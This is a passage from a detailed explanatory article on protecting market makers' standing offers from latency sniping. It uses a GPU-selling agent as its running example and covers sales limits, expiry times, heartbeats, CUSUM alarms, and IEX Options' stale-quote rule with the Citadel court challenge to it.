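The limit on sales cuts the loss per jump from $6 to $1.50, which raises the break-even point from one jump an hour to four. It does better than the higher price in every column because it takes away most of the bot's profit while costing ordinary customers almost nothing.

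The table leaves out reading the wholesale price more often because that would hardly help. An agent that read it every 5 seconds and reacted instantly would still beat the bot only one time in ten, and would lose an average of $5.40 per jump.

### Raising the price

A wider price makes ordinary customers pay for the losses to snipers, even in the many hours when no jump occurs. How well it protects the agent depends on how the reference price moves. For the asset with 60% yearly volatility, whose price moves constantly, doubling the half-spread from 2 to 4 basis points cuts the expected loss at a four-second exposure from 0.4 basis points to 0.05. Against a jump from $2.00 to $2.40, however, raising the GPU price by 10 cents prevents only a third of the loss. A wider price therefore suits reference prices that move often and by small amounts.

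The new price also has to be in place before the move. Gao and Wang estimated what an offer to sell General Electric shares was worth to its maker, using one day of trading data from October 2016. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, an offer at the best price on the exchange was worth about 0.15 cents. With a delay of 0.8 seconds, the same offer lost about 0.28 cents, and the best choice was to ask one tick more. That higher offer was worth only about 3% as much as the faster maker's, because hardly anyone accepted it. Once the delay is long enough, widening the price has nearly the same effect as withdrawing.

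### Selling less at a time

How low the agent can set its limit depends on how ordinary customers arrive. The results below assume they arrive at random, one a minute on average.

| Most hours sold between readings | Loss per jump | Customers turned away per day | Break-even jumps per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $1.50 | Fewer than two a month | 4.0 |
| 3 | $0.90 | 6 | 6.6 |
| 2 | $0.60 | 47 | 9.7 |
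| 1 | $0.30 | 307 | 15.7 |

The agent has about 1,440 customers a day, so a limit of 1 turns away more than a fifth of them, while a limit of 3 turns away fewer than one in 200, who can try again half a minute later. Honest customers with large orders suffer most. Somebody who needs 20 hours at a limit of 5 has to spread the purchase over a minute or more, and the agent would do better to give that customer a separate quote.

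A limit has to apply to all sales together, because the bot can get around a per-customer limit by opening several accounts. The agent should also reset the count only once the new price is in force. If it resets the count when a new reading arrives, the old price is still up for the 5 seconds the agent needs to decide and act, and the bot can buy another 5 hours.

Options exchanges offer a related protection called a fill limit. An options dealer may have quotes on hundreds of contracts that all depend on the same share, and a jump in the share's price makes most of them wrong at once. Small sizes don't help much, because a sniper can trade a little against every quote. The dealer can tell the exchange to pull all the dealer's quotes on options on that share after, for example, 200 contracts have traded within a second. The exchange then does so without waiting for a message from the dealer.

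After reaching its limit, the GPU agent starts selling again at its next reading, whereas a dealer that reaches a fill limit stays out until it sends new quotes. A burst of honest orders can trigger the fill limit just as a sniper can. The total filled can also exceed the limit, because the last order may be large.

### Expiry times and leases

Expiry is the safest default because it works even if the agent crashes or loses its connection. A new price or a withdrawal has to reach the venue before it takes effect, but an offer with an expiry time lapses without any further message.

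Suppose the GPU agent fails at midnight, the wholesale price jumps at one o'clock, and the company notices at eight. Without an expiry time, the bot can buy at the old price for seven hours. If each offer expires 35 seconds after the reading it was based on, the old offers are gone before the price jumps. A shorter expiry would leave gaps between offers, because the agent waits 30 seconds for its next reading and needs 5 more to post the new price. The expiry doesn't protect against an ordinary jump while the agent is running, because the bot can buy within a second, so the limit on sales is still needed.

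Computer scientists studied the same problem in the 1980s, when workstations began to keep copies of files from a central server. In the Andrew system, the server notified each workstation when a file changed. If it could not reach a workstation, the change went ahead, and that workstation might use the old copy for up to ten minutes, until its next check.

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposes a time limit on workstations' copies of files. A lease prevents the server from changing a file for a fixed period, such as ten seconds, without the workstation's approval. During that period the workstation can use its copy without checking with the server, and afterwards it has to check. If the server needs to change the file and a workstation does not answer, the server waits until the lease runs out. A crash or a lost message therefore causes a short delay but never leaves a workstation using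 an outdated copy.

Short leases turned out to be cheap. From a record of real file use, Gray and Cheriton calculated that ten-second leases would bring the server's total traffic to within 4.5% of what leases without end would achieve. Several details of their design carry over to offers:

- The useful life of a lease is shorter than its stated life by the time it takes to arrive plus an allowance for clock error. An offer that lapses before a customer's program can answer it is no use to anybody.
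- Clock errors are dangerous in one direction only. If the clock that enforces the expiry runs slow, the offer stays open too long. If it runs fast, the agent merely loses a few sales.
- A server that restarts after a crash can wait for the longest lease it ever grants, and then be sure that none is outstanding. An agent that has lost its records can do the same with its offers.
- For files that many workstations use, the server can renew everyone's lease at regular intervals. To change such a file, it leaves it out of the next renewal. A maker can likewise withdraw an offer by not renewing it.

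A lease is stricter than most expiry times because the server gives up the right to change the file early. An agent that wants to keep the right to change its offer early has to say so.

### Heartbeats

Short expiry times require many renewals. According to the *Overview* in Polymarket's developer documentation, one IP address can send at most 120,000 single orders in ten minutes. At that limit, a maker with 5,000 offers could renew each one no more than once every 25 seconds, unless it sent them in batches.

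A heartbeat is a short signal that the agent sends at regular intervals to cover all its offers. If the signals stop, the venue cancels everything. Under Cboe's *Automatic Cancel on Disconnect or Malfunction*, the exchange operator cancels a member's open orders after two silent intervals of at least 5 seconds each. Kraken's *Cancel on Disconnect* describes a countdown that cancels all of a customer's orders on that cryptocurrency exchange unless the customer keeps restarting it. Polymarket expects a signal every 5 seconds and cancels after 10 seconds of silence, though it may take up to 5 more seconds to detect the lapse. Heartbeats protect against breakdowns, but all of these are far too slow to stop a sniper after a jump.

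Heartbeat cancellations are also less reliable than expiry times, because the venue has to notice the maker's silence and cancel the orders. Polymarket's *Send heartbeat* warns that neither the timing nor the success of the cancellation is guaranteed. On its market for perpetual futures (contracts that track a price and have no end date), Polymarket can also cancel a maker's orders when the connection drops. This fails if Polymarket's own gateway crashes, and one setting may cancel new orders that the maker has placed over a replacement connection. In June 2026, Polymarket (2026) added a switch to the same market that cancels all orders at a chosen time. It works at most ten times a day, so a maker cannot use it for routine withdrawals.

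A bigger weakness is that a heartbeat shows only that a program can send messages. A program that has lost its price sources, as Quoine's did, can go on sending heartbeats for days. The agent should send them only while its latest price reading is recent enough. On Polymarket, one heartbeat also covers all orders under the same access key. If two programs share a key and one crashes, the other's heartbeats keep the crashed program's offers open, so each program should have its own key.

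### Replacing offers too often, and never

If an agent's offer is still at a suitable price, leaving it alone is often better than replacing it every second to keep it from going stale. On an exchange, the agent loses its place in the queue each time it replaces an offer. Gao and Wang found another drawback, using a model without queues. The price can move while a new offer is on its way, so the offer may arrive at a level the agent did not intend, or trade at once on bad terms.

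In one simulated run, the maker could act every second and its messages took 0.02 seconds. It sent only 129 offers to sell and 35 to buy, and 13 of each traded. This matters less for the GPU agent, which has no queue and would lose almost nothing by renewing an unchanged offer.

The opposite extreme is a maker that can never cancel. Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Market Making with Persistent Orders*, analyze a maker that posts a new sell offer every round. Each offer stands until the market price reaches it, and the maker then buys the unit back in a second market. They compare the maker's profit with that of the best fixed price, chosen with hindsight. Part of the shortfall grows very slowly with the number of rounds. The rest depends on how far the two markets' prices move while offers are waiting, and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that no pricing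 policy can avoid this part.

Offers without an expiry time pile up. If the buy-back price changes by an amount $\delta$ in round $k$, the exposure to that change is $(k-1)\,\delta$, because every offer from the earlier rounds may still be open. Suppose an agent adds an offer of one GPU-hour at $2.30 every minute and nobody buys because rivals are cheaper. After 100 minutes it has 100 GPU-hours on offer. If the wholesale price then jumps to $2.60, the agent can lose $30. If each offer lapsed after five minutes, only 5 GPU-hours would be open and the loss would be $1.50. The paper leaves for future work the case where the maker can cancel offers, so it does not show how much of the shortfall an expiry time would remove in general.

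Size and expiry can also substitute for each other. When a price wanders and its typical move is much larger than the margin, the expected loss grows roughly with the square root of how long the offer stays open. An agent that halves the size of its offer can then leave it open about four times as long for the same expected loss.

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Latency and Inventory Risk in Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to choose the price, size and duration of each offer together. They simulated random delays of 30 to 100 milliseconds and penalized offers more the longer they stood and the more volatile the market was. The program outperformed earlier learning-based market makers on four real datasets, but it also predicts price trends, so the results are weak evidence for choosing expiry times this way.

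### Quoting only on request

An agent can also post no binding price and instead check the wholesale price each time a customer asks, then offer a price that holds for perhaps 5 seconds. This suits large orders and customers the agent knows, but ordinary customers wait a little longer and find it harder to compare sellers.

Expiry works less well against a bot that asks for a new quote every 5 seconds, because the bot always holds a valid quote and accepts it when the wholesale price jumps. The agent has then in effect given the bot a standing offer. It has to limit how many hours it has under quote at any moment, or stop answering customers who ask constantly and buy only after jumps. The agent can identify these customers, which a maker on an anonymous exchange cannot do.

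### How long a price holds in agent commerce

In most new protocols for shopping by AI agents, a seller's listing shows a price and a checkout session then fixes it. In the Universal Commerce Protocol's (UCP's) *Schema Reference*, cart totals are only estimates. A checkout expires at the time the seller sets, or after six hours if the seller sets none.

A six-hour expiry is harmless for shoes but long for goods with volatile costs. For the asset with 60% yearly volatility, an offer to sell at 2 basis points above the market loses about 62 basis points on average if the buyer can wait six hours to decide. If the GPU price jumps every two hours on average, a bot that opens a checkout has a 95% chance of seeing at least one jump before the checkout lapses. A seller of such goods should always send its own expiry time, limit the quantity in open checkouts, and state in its terms whether the price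 can change before the checkout lapses.

The seller may also find it hard to back out of such an offer. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, requires the seller to sign the checkout. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, this signals "that they will fulfill this cart". AP2 treats a UCP checkout as the seller's formal offer, so a seller that uses both and leaves out the expiry time may have unintentionally signed a six-hour offer.

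AP2 limits the buyer's side too. A buyer can sign an instruction such as "buy these shoes when the price drops below $100" and leave the purchase to an agent. The documentation recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish the task. This instruction resembles a standing bid, except that only the buyer's own agent can act on it.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), an open standard from Stripe, OpenAI and Meta according to Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*, has two time limits that are easy to mistake for a price guarantee. The first is how often sellers can update their product listings. In late 2025, OpenAI's *Key concepts* allowed updates as often as every 15 minutes, so a listed price could easily be that old. ChatGPT then contacts the seller's server to create the checkout, which lets the seller quote a current price. The second limit is the expiry time on the buyer's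 payment token, which also carries a maximum amount, according to Eco, a payments company. The token's limits protect the buyer from being overcharged, but they don't fix how long the seller's price holds.

When a maker signs its offers and someone else holds them, as on Polymarket, the expiry time has to be part of the signed message. Polymarket's *Create Order* describes a one-minute safety margin that designers may overlook. For an order to last 30 seconds, the agent has to set the expiry 90 seconds ahead.

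### When to suspend

A limit on sales also raises the threshold for suspending offers. With a limit of 5 hours, the GPU agent should stop selling when the chance of a jump in the next minute reaches 1 in 15, up from 1 in 60 without a limit. If one in ten customers who find no offer leaves for good, the limit raises the threshold from about 18% to 73%. The noon price revision has a 20% chance of a jump, so an agent that loses customers at this rate should withdraw if it has no limit and stay open if it has one.

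The agent should still suspend its offers in three situations. The first is a brief period when a large move is nearly certain, such as a penalty kick. The second is when every price that covers the losses is too high for customers. The third is when the agent has no recent reading, since it can't tell whether any price is right.

The agent can suspend sales without relying on a withdrawal message. If its offers lapse after 35 seconds and it stops renewing them at 11:54, all of them will be gone by 11:55, even if its connection fails in between. Also sending a withdrawal message at 11:54 would clear them sooner, and if the message never arrives, the offers will still expire by 11:55.

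## Choosing the signal that triggers withdrawal

An agent that stops renewing its offers at 11:54 is using the clock as its trigger. Most price jumps don't happen at a fixed time, so the agent needs other triggers too. It can watch its own data, related prices, its own sales or the calendar.

| What the trigger watches | Example for the GPU agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own data | The last wholesale reading is more than 35 seconds old | A fresh reading can be wrong a second later |
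| Related prices and supplies | A bigger wholesaler raises its price | The two prices may not move together |
| The agent's own sales | Five hours sold within ten seconds | The agent has already lost money |
| The calendar | The wholesaler revises its prices at noon | Most jumps follow no schedule |

### Checking the agent's own data

If the GPU agent's latest wholesale reading is more than 35 seconds old, something has broken, and the agent should not renew its offers. This trigger almost never fires by mistake, but it only detects breakdowns.

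In blockchain applications, a designer can easily expect too much of an age check. A program on a blockchain cannot look up outside prices, so it relies on services called oracles that write prices onto the chain. Chainlink, the largest oracle service, typically publishes a new price when the market has moved by a set percentage, such as half a percent, or when a set time has passed, such as one hour. Each price includes the time of its last update, and a careful application rejects any price older than the application's age limit.

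The limit on a price's age has to be longer than the oracle's longest interval between updates. An application that refused ether prices older than ten minutes would often refuse good ones, because at 60% yearly volatility the price takes about 36 minutes on average to move by half a percent. With a limit just over an hour, the check catches an oracle that has stopped, but it permits any error smaller than half a percent. A lender that requires far more collateral than it lends can tolerate these errors, but a maker with a half-spread of 2 basis points can't, because half a percent is 25 times its margin.

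Checking a price's age still matters. When the cryptocurrency LUNA collapsed in May 2022, Chainlink's LUNA price stopped at about 10.7 cents while the market price fell to about a cent. People deposited LUNA at the frozen price on Venus, a lending application, and borrowed other tokens against it, leaving Venus with a loss of about $11 million. An age check would have rejected the frozen price once the next update was overdue.

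Age checks also fail if a source keeps stamping an old price with the current time. A second source reveals the fault, since the two will soon disagree, but the agent cannot tell which is right. With three sources it can use the middle price, which a single faulty source cannot push outside the range of the other two. This method reacts more slowly, because the middle price moves only after a second source has changed.

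Pyth, another oracle, publishes each price with a confidence interval, a band that widens when its data providers disagree. An application can refuse a price whose band is too wide, or use whichever end of the band is worse for the customer. The GPU agent could compare three wholesale sources in a similar way. If they show $1.98, $2.00 and $2.02, its price of $2.10 is above all of them. If they show $2.00, $2.07 and $2.15, the agent may be selling below cost, and it should raise its price or withdraw. Sources also disagree briefly after a real price jump, because some update sooner than others, so this check sometimes gives a few seconds' warning.

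### Dates and public warnings

A calendar trigger needs no detection, but the designer has to choose how early to withdraw. In the earlier example, the noon revision costs an agent that stays open $1.20 on average, while a minute without an offer costs it 10 cents. Withdrawing a minute earlier therefore pays if the revision has more than a 1 in 12 chance of coming in that minute. If past revisions have nearly always come between 11:58 and 12:01, the agent has no reason to stop selling at 11:50.

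An insurer that sells policies at published rates has a standing offer, and the risk behind it jumps when a storm approaches. Home insurers in hurricane regions therefore stop selling new policies, and stop increasing the cover on existing ones, at a set trigger. Some stop when a named storm enters a box on the map, and others when officials issue a warning. Citizens, Florida's state-backed insurer, stops when the authorities issue a tropical storm or hurricane watch or warning for any part of the state. Policies it has already sold stay in force.

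The halt covers a large area because an insurer earns little on a policy compared with what it can lose. Suppose a year's policy leaves the insurer $800 after expected claims, and a storm that hits the house would do $50,000 of damage on average. Selling the policy loses money once the chance of a hit exceeds 1.6%. A storm two days out can pose that much risk along hundreds of miles of coast, most of which it will miss. The halt is therefore a false alarm for most houses, but it does little harm because most people who wanted a policy that week can buy it the next. The insurer cannot raise its price for a few days instead because regulators have to approve its rates.

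A storm warning is also easier for customers to verify than a private trigger. Anyone can check whether the storm is in the box, so a customer the insurer turns away has little reason to suspect a pretext. But customers can also see the storm coming and buy a policy the day before it enters the box, so the box has to be big enough that a storm at its edge is not yet much of a threat.

### False alarms and late alarms

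Some warning signs are too noisy for the agent to act on a single reading. Suppose the wholesaler publishes how many of its machines are free, and the agent checks the number every 10 seconds. In quiet times, 25% of checks show a fall since the last one. When a shortage is building, 75% do, and the wholesale price jumps to $2.40 two minutes after the shortage begins. A single fall is weak evidence of a shortage, since the agent sees one every 40 seconds on average in quiet times.

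The British statistician E. S. Page published a solution in 1954 for factories that wanted to know when a machine had started to make faulty parts. The method, called CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), keeps a running score

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + w_t), \qquad w_t = \log\frac{\Pr(x_t \mid \text{change})}{\Pr(x_t \mid \text{no change})},$$

where $x_t$ is the latest observation. It raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. Evidence for a change increases the score and evidence against it reduces the score, which never drops below zero, so a long quiet period does not delay the next alarm.

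Here a fall is three times as likely in a shortage as in quiet times, and any other reading is a third as likely. The two weights are therefore equal and opposite, so the agent can add 1 for a fall and subtract 1 otherwise, keeping the score at 0 or above. If the readings are other, fall, fall, other, fall, fall, fall, fall, the score goes 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. With a threshold of 5, the agent withdraws at the eighth reading, 80 seconds in.

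The threshold sets the balance between false alarms and late ones. The table assumes that the agent withdraws for five minutes after every alarm, that 12 shortages a day each lead to a jump costing $6, and that the agent has no limit on sales. The daily cost includes the ordinary sales lost during every withdrawal, justified or not, and the losses from jumps that happen before an alarm.

| Threshold | Average time to a false alarm | Jumps avoided | Cost per day |
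|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 minutes | 97% | $51 |
| 4 | 39 minutes | 89% | $30 |
| 5 | 2 hours | 80% | $25 |
| 6 | 6 hours | 63% | $32 |
| 7 | 18 hours | 51% | $39 |
| No trigger | Never | 0% | $72 |

Each extra point roughly triples the time between false alarms but delays a true alarm by only about 20 seconds. This is why adding up evidence works much better than reacting to each reading. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that no rule with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay than this one, if the designer knows the probabilities before and after the change.

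The trigger is worth less if the agent already limits its sales. With a sales limit of 5 hours between readings, jumps cost $18 a day without a trigger. The best trigger, now with a threshold of 6, cuts this to about $12. If one in ten of the customers turned away leaves for good, as in the earlier example, each five-minute withdrawal costs $5.50. A correct alarm then saves only 50 cents without the sales limit and loses $4 with it, so the agent should ignore the signal and keep selling.

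The calculation treats readings as independent. But a big customer might rent machines in several steps, so the number of free machines would fall several times in a row without a shortage. False alarms would then be more common than the table shows. A designer should test the rule on recorded data and choose the threshold that would have cost least.

### Watching the agent's own sales

The agent can also apply CUSUM to its own trades, counting those after which the price moved against it. Simpler rules, such as withdrawing after a run of losing trades, are noisy. If the price rises after half of all ordinary sales, a run of five losing sales happens by chance about once every 62 sales. A run of ten happens only about once every 2,000 sales, but an agent that waits for it has already lost on ten trades.

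A trigger based on sales acts only after sales have happened, but it can catch problems that nobody foresaw. If someone misplaces a decimal point and the agent offers GPU-hours at 21 cents, every reading is fresh, all the sources agree and the wholesale price is stable. The only sign of trouble is that customers are suddenly buying very fast. The limit on sales caps the loss in each interval, but the agent would resume selling at 21 cents after every reading. It should stop selling and alert a person if it reaches the limit several times in a row.

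### How IEX Options detects a stale quote

A related price is most useful when it moves first and the offer's price follows it almost mechanically. Share options are an example, because an option's price depends mostly on the price of the share. When the share moves, makers race to update their quotes on all its options.

IEX Options, the new American exchange discussed earlier, runs the update for its market makers. Its Options Risk Parameter is probably the most fully documented withdrawal trigger in use, because the exchange had to publish the formula in its rulebook. The SEC order approving the exchange describes the trigger as follows.

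1. Every incoming order and quote passes through a coil of optical fiber that delays it by 350 microseconds. The delay does not apply to the market data that IEX receives from other exchanges.
2. Meanwhile, IEX reads live quotes from eleven exchanges and looks for a move in the share price.
3. It estimates how far the option's price should follow, using the Black-Scholes formula, a standard way to value an option from the share price, the strike, the time left and the expected volatility. IEX recalculates the volatility figure every half hour.
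4. If the best price for the option on other exchanges should change by at least 0.1% to the maker's disadvantage, the rule fires.
5. IEX then cancels the maker's quote or moves it to the predicted price, whichever the maker chose when it sent the quote.

Suppose the best bid for an option on other exchanges is $2.00 and the option's price moves about 50 cents for each dollar the share moves (a delta of 0.5). If the share drops 4 cents, the option should drop 2 cents, or 1%. IEX then cancels a maker's $2.00 bid or lowers it to $1.98, but leaves a $1.97 bid unchanged.

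The coil gives IEX time to adjust the bid. Suppose news of the share price reaches everybody at the same time, and a sniper's order gets to IEX 100 microseconds later. The order reaches the matching engine 450 microseconds after the news, and by then IEX has adjusted the bid. The maker's own cancellation would not have helped, because it has to pass through the same coil. The protection therefore covers only changes that the formula can predict. For example, if bad news raises a share's expected volatility without moving its price, the rule does not help the maker.

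IEX acts only if the predicted price, rounded to the nearest step the exchange allows, differs from the current one. For an option quoted in whole cents, it therefore ignores a predicted change of less than half a cent. Half a cent is 0.1% of $5, so for options priced below $5 this rounding is a stricter test than the 0.1% threshold.

Another setting requires at least 200 microseconds to pass before the rule can fire again for the same option on the same side of the market, which keeps a burst of small moves in the share price from triggering it repeatedly. IEX can also restrict the rule to options within a chosen range of deltas, but its initial range, 0 to 1, excludes no options.

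IEX narrowed the rule while the application was pending. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 to a Proposed Rule Change* (2025) shows that the first version let IEX adjust the length of the delay and compared the expected change in the option's price with the price of the share. The share's price was a poor basis for comparison. If a $600 share drops by 6 cents, an option worth $1 with a delta of 0.5 should lose 3 cents, which is 3% of the option's price but only 0.005% of the share's. The amendment fixed the delay and measured the change against the option's price. A later amendment wrote the initial threshold into the rulebook, so IEX has to file a proposed rule change to alter it.

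### How rarely the rule fires

IEX tested the rule on price records for more than a thousand groups of options from selected days in February 2025, including the busiest, quietest and most volatile. It set the threshold to zero and assumed that it always matched the best price in the market and that every maker used the protection on every quote. These choices make the rule fire more often than it would in practice.

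| Options | Share of the trading day affected | Time per day |
|---|---|---|
| Average option | Well under 0.001% | Under a quarter of a second |
| Groups quoted in the smallest price steps | Under 0.01% on average | Under 2.4 seconds |
| Other groups | 0.0005% | About a tenth of a second |
| SPY, the most heavily traded group | Under 0.2% | Under 47 seconds |

A second test, on a week in July 2025, stayed within the same limits. IEX concluded that an ordinary investor's order has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of arriving while the rule is adjusting a quote. That figure is an average over all options, most of which hardly trade. For options on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index, the table's limit works out to 1 in 500. Even so, investors who don't time orders to the microsecond will seldom run into the rule.

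The estimates are much less informative about how much trading the rule affects. In London, races took up a tiny part of the day but about a fifth of the trading volume. SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, similarly said of the IEX proposal that the rule may be triggered most around the open and the close, or in volatile periods, when trading is heaviest. The SEC replied that counting lost trades would be misleading, because a tool that stops snipers should reduce their trades.

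The SEC's answer is reasonable for snipers, but a count of lost trades by type of customer would have been better evidence than time alone. IEX had such figures for its share market, where a similar rule has protected some orders since 2020. Brokers acting for institutions completed about 90% of the trades they attempted against displayed offers there, and firms trading for themselves completed about 35%. The gap suggests that the share rule mostly affects fast traders, although other differences between the two groups may contribute.

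### Citadel's objections

Citadel Securities, one of the largest market makers in the United States, led the opposition. It called the proposal an "unprecedented quote-canceling scheme" (Perera, 2025, *Citadel Securities Asks 11th Circ. To Scope SEC's IEX Order*).

One of Citadel's complaints was that makers on IEX would not have to stand by their prices. It likened the rule to a last look, a maker's right to see an acceptance and then refuse it. The SEC answered that the maker cannot see incoming orders or choose among them, and that the formula responds to the share price whether or not anybody has tried to trade. It also pointed out that other exchanges have long offered fill limits and similar tools, which have settings nobody else can see and often cancel hundreds of quotes at once. The IEX rule removes only the quotes that the formula marks as stale.

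Citadel reasonably asked why makers would offer better prices on IEX than elsewhere if the IEX rule were the same as older tools. IEX gave a fair answer, that the older tools limit other risks and do little against sniping, but in doing so it conceded that its rule is new. The SEC also called the rule novel for an options exchange.

Another dispute concerned the rule that American brokers generally cannot trade at a worse price than the best one displayed. If IEX shows the best price for an option, the rule applies even when a broker suspects that the IEX quote is about to be withdrawn. The SEC held that a delay of 350 microseconds is too short to matter. An options quote already takes roughly 185 to 341 microseconds to travel from the other exchanges' main data centers in New Jersey to the data center that consolidates prices, and it then has to travel on to the broker.

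Citadel also argued that the rule discriminates, because only registered market makers can use it. The SEC agreed that market makers benefit directly but found that the benefit matched the risks they take. Market makers account for more than 99% of open options orders and quotes, and they must keep quoting for much of the day. There are about 1.5 million listed options, compared with some 11,000 listed shares, so they have far more quotes to correct when prices move. Maven Securities told the SEC that it spends around $5 million a year defending itself against sniping and still loses money to it.

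Both sides had a stake in the rule. CTC, a market maker that supported IEX, observed that the two largest firms in its line of business opposed the rule while three smaller ones backed it. One would expect that pattern if the rule makes expensive speed less valuable.

Citadel asked a federal appeals court to overturn the approval. At the hearing on April 28, 2026, its lawyer, Eugene Scalia, said the rule "discriminated in favor of one sophisticated set of market participants", according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026).

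On May 29, in *Citadel Securities LLC versus U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Rosenbaum, 2026), an Eleventh Circuit panel ruled against Citadel. Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange* (2026) reports that the judges found substantial evidence that sniping harms the options market and that the rule targets it accurately. They also rejected the claims that the rule is discriminatory and anticompetitive. According to InvestmentNews' *Citadel loses SEC fight as appeals court upholds IEX options trading speedbump* (2026), the opinion puts the cost of sniping to investors at roughly $5 billion a year, about what Aquilina and colleagues estimated for stock markets worldwide.

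The ruling settles that the exchange may use the rule, but it is weaker evidence that the rule works well, because the court asked only whether the SEC had enough evidence for its decision. Yale Journal on Regulation's *Eleventh Circuit Review—Reviewed* notes that the unanimous panel deferred to the SEC on whether there was a problem and whether the remedy would work.

### The first two months

IEX Options opened on October 2, 2026, as the exchange had planned, and OCC (2026), the clearing house for American options, confirmed the opening. The exchange is adding options in stages, and IEX expects makers to use the rule for only some of their quotes. OCC's announcement contains no trading figures. Two months is also a short time to judge whether spreads are narrower, especially with only some options listed and some makers using the rule. It would be useful to compare protected and unprotected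 quotes for the same option, though makers will probably choose protection where they expect the most sniping, which could skew the results.

The GPU agent could adopt most of the design. Suppose a bigger wholesaler usually changes its price first, and past records show that the agent's own wholesaler follows by about four-fifths of the change. If the bigger wholesaler raises its price from $2.00 to $2.40, the agent predicts a wholesale price of $2.32. That is above its $2.10 offer, so it should withdraw or reprice at once. If the bigger wholesaler raises its price by 5 cents, the agent predicts $2.04 and leaves its offer alone. Like IEX, the agent can set the formula and the response in advance, but it should be more careful than IEX about publishing the formula, since people could then see which signal to fake.

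The agent would still lack the coil. A bot that checks the bigger wholesaler every second would detect the rise as soon as the agent did, and could buy at $2.10 before the new price took effect. The prediction would be of little use unless the agent's API held each order for a few seconds before filling it.

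## Having acceptances wait instead of withdrawing

The GPU agent loses to the bot because the bot's order reaches the API before the agent's withdrawal takes effect. A venue's operator can make a slightly late withdrawal still count by holding each acceptance for a moment, processing cancellations ahead of acceptances, or collecting all orders and clearing them together in an auction at short intervals.

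### One price jump, step by step

The maker in the first section is offering 1,000 shares at $10.01 on a small exchange when the price on the large one jumps to $10.06. Suppose a sniper's order reaches the small exchange 2 milliseconds after the jump and the maker's cancellation arrives at 5 milliseconds.

| Rule on the small exchange | What happens after the jump | Maker's loss |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 2 ms: the order trades at $10.01. 5 ms: the cancellation comes too late. | $50 |
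| 10 ms delay on everyone | 12 ms: the order trades at $10.01. 15 ms: the cancellation comes too late. | $50 |
| 10 ms delay on takers only | 5 ms: the cancellation removes the offer. 12 ms: the order finds nothing to buy. | None |
| Blocks every 100 ms, cancellations first | 60 ms: the block closes. The exchange processes the cancellation and then the order, which finds nothing. | None |
| Auction every 100 ms | 60 ms: the auction closes without the maker's offer, so nobody can buy it. | None |

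Delaying takers protects the maker if the delay is longer than the 3 milliseconds by which the maker trails the sniper. With blocks and auctions, protection also depends on chance, because the exchange may close one after the sniper's order arrives but before the maker's cancellation does. With 100-millisecond intervals, this happens about 3% of the time. If the exchange uses blocks, the maker then loses the full $50.

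In an auction the maker would probably lose much less, because everyone trades at a single price and snipers have to outbid one another. If two snipers each want all 1,000 shares and will pay up to $10.06, the price rises to about $10.06 and the maker gets what the shares are worth. This competition is a large part of why Budish and colleagues proposed frequent auctions, and it protects even a maker that is several seconds late. The protection fails if there is only one sniper, because the auction could then settle anywhere between $10.01 and $10.06.

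### Delaying everyone

A uniform delay leaves messages in the same order as before, as Aldrich and Friedman (2019) point out in *Order Protection through Delayed Messaging*. It helps only if something can bypass it, such as the exchange's own repricing of certain offers. IEX's share market does this for pegged orders, which are offers that the exchange reprices automatically when the best price in the country changes. This explains the table's second row, which may look surprising because popular accounts credit this kind of delay with protecting investors.

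In Aldrich and Friedman's model, a delay with protected pegged orders usually lowers trading costs and leaves fewer snipers per maker, but it also makes investors wait longer. Pegged orders are normally hidden, and exchanges fill visible orders at the same price first, so the queue behind the visible orders grows as more investors use pegged ones. The delay also leaves some orders unprotected. In IEX's records for December 2016, about 7% of the volume came from trading firms taking offers at the best bid or ask, which the model treats as sniping of unprotected orders.

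*Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) compares the two kinds of delay in a laboratory experiment. People traded against a computer that could cancel its orders, and they could pay for a faster connection. In some rounds the delay applied only to the people, and in others it also applied to the computer's cancellations. Delaying only the people reduced their spending on speed by about a fifth, while delaying everyone did not reduce it. This modest effect suggests that traders keep buying speed if they think they might still win.

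### Cancellations first

Hyperliquid, the largest decentralized exchange for perpetual futures, processes cancellations before acceptances within each block. (A decentralized exchange runs on a network of computers that agree on the order of events.) In *Beyond Latency*, Mahadik ranks this rule as almost as important to market makers as speed.

How much the rule helps depends on how long the blocks are. Zhai (2026), in *Public Trader Identity*, reconstructed the exchange's order books for July 2026 from 17.1 billion messages and found a median gap of 67.6 milliseconds between blocks. At that gap, a maker that trails a sniper by 3 milliseconds would miss the block roughly one time in twenty, but one that trails by a second would miss it every time, so the rule doesn't help an agent that takes that long to decide to cancel.

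Spreads on Hyperliquid are narrow, averaging 0.20 basis points for bitcoin and 0.92 across the ten most active markets. But the exchange differs from others in many ways, so this is weak evidence for the rule. Zhai also found that makers still lose heavily to a small group of takers. Ten seconds after a trade by the 5% of wallets that were worst for makers, the price had moved against the maker by an average of 3.11 basis points, after adjusting for the market, order size, volatility and similar factors. For three-quarters of wallets, this movement hardly differed from one group to the next. The rule can't protect makers from takers who trade before any public price has moved, because the maker has no reason to cancel yet.

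Processing trades in blocks doesn't stop traders from competing to go first if they can pay for an earlier place in the block. *The Viability of Blockchain Markets under Discrete Clearing and Paid Priority* (2026) models informed traders who want to buy from the same automated pool in the next block, where each purchase raises the price for the next buyer. If the first buyer pays 1 cent above the starting price, the next buyer of the same amount pays 3 cents above it, so traders will pay to go first.

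On many blockchains, the party that assembles a block decides the order of its transactions and may favor whoever pays most. *The Monotone Priority System* (2026) proposes letting the exchange's program decide instead. The program gives each type of instruction a priority number, and a block is valid only if it runs from the highest number to the lowest. If an exchange gave cancellations a higher number than acceptances, a sniper could not pay to get ahead of a cancellation in the same block. The only restriction is that an instruction cannot have a higher priority than any instruction it calls, which makes the numbers easy to check.

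### Evidence for and against delaying takers

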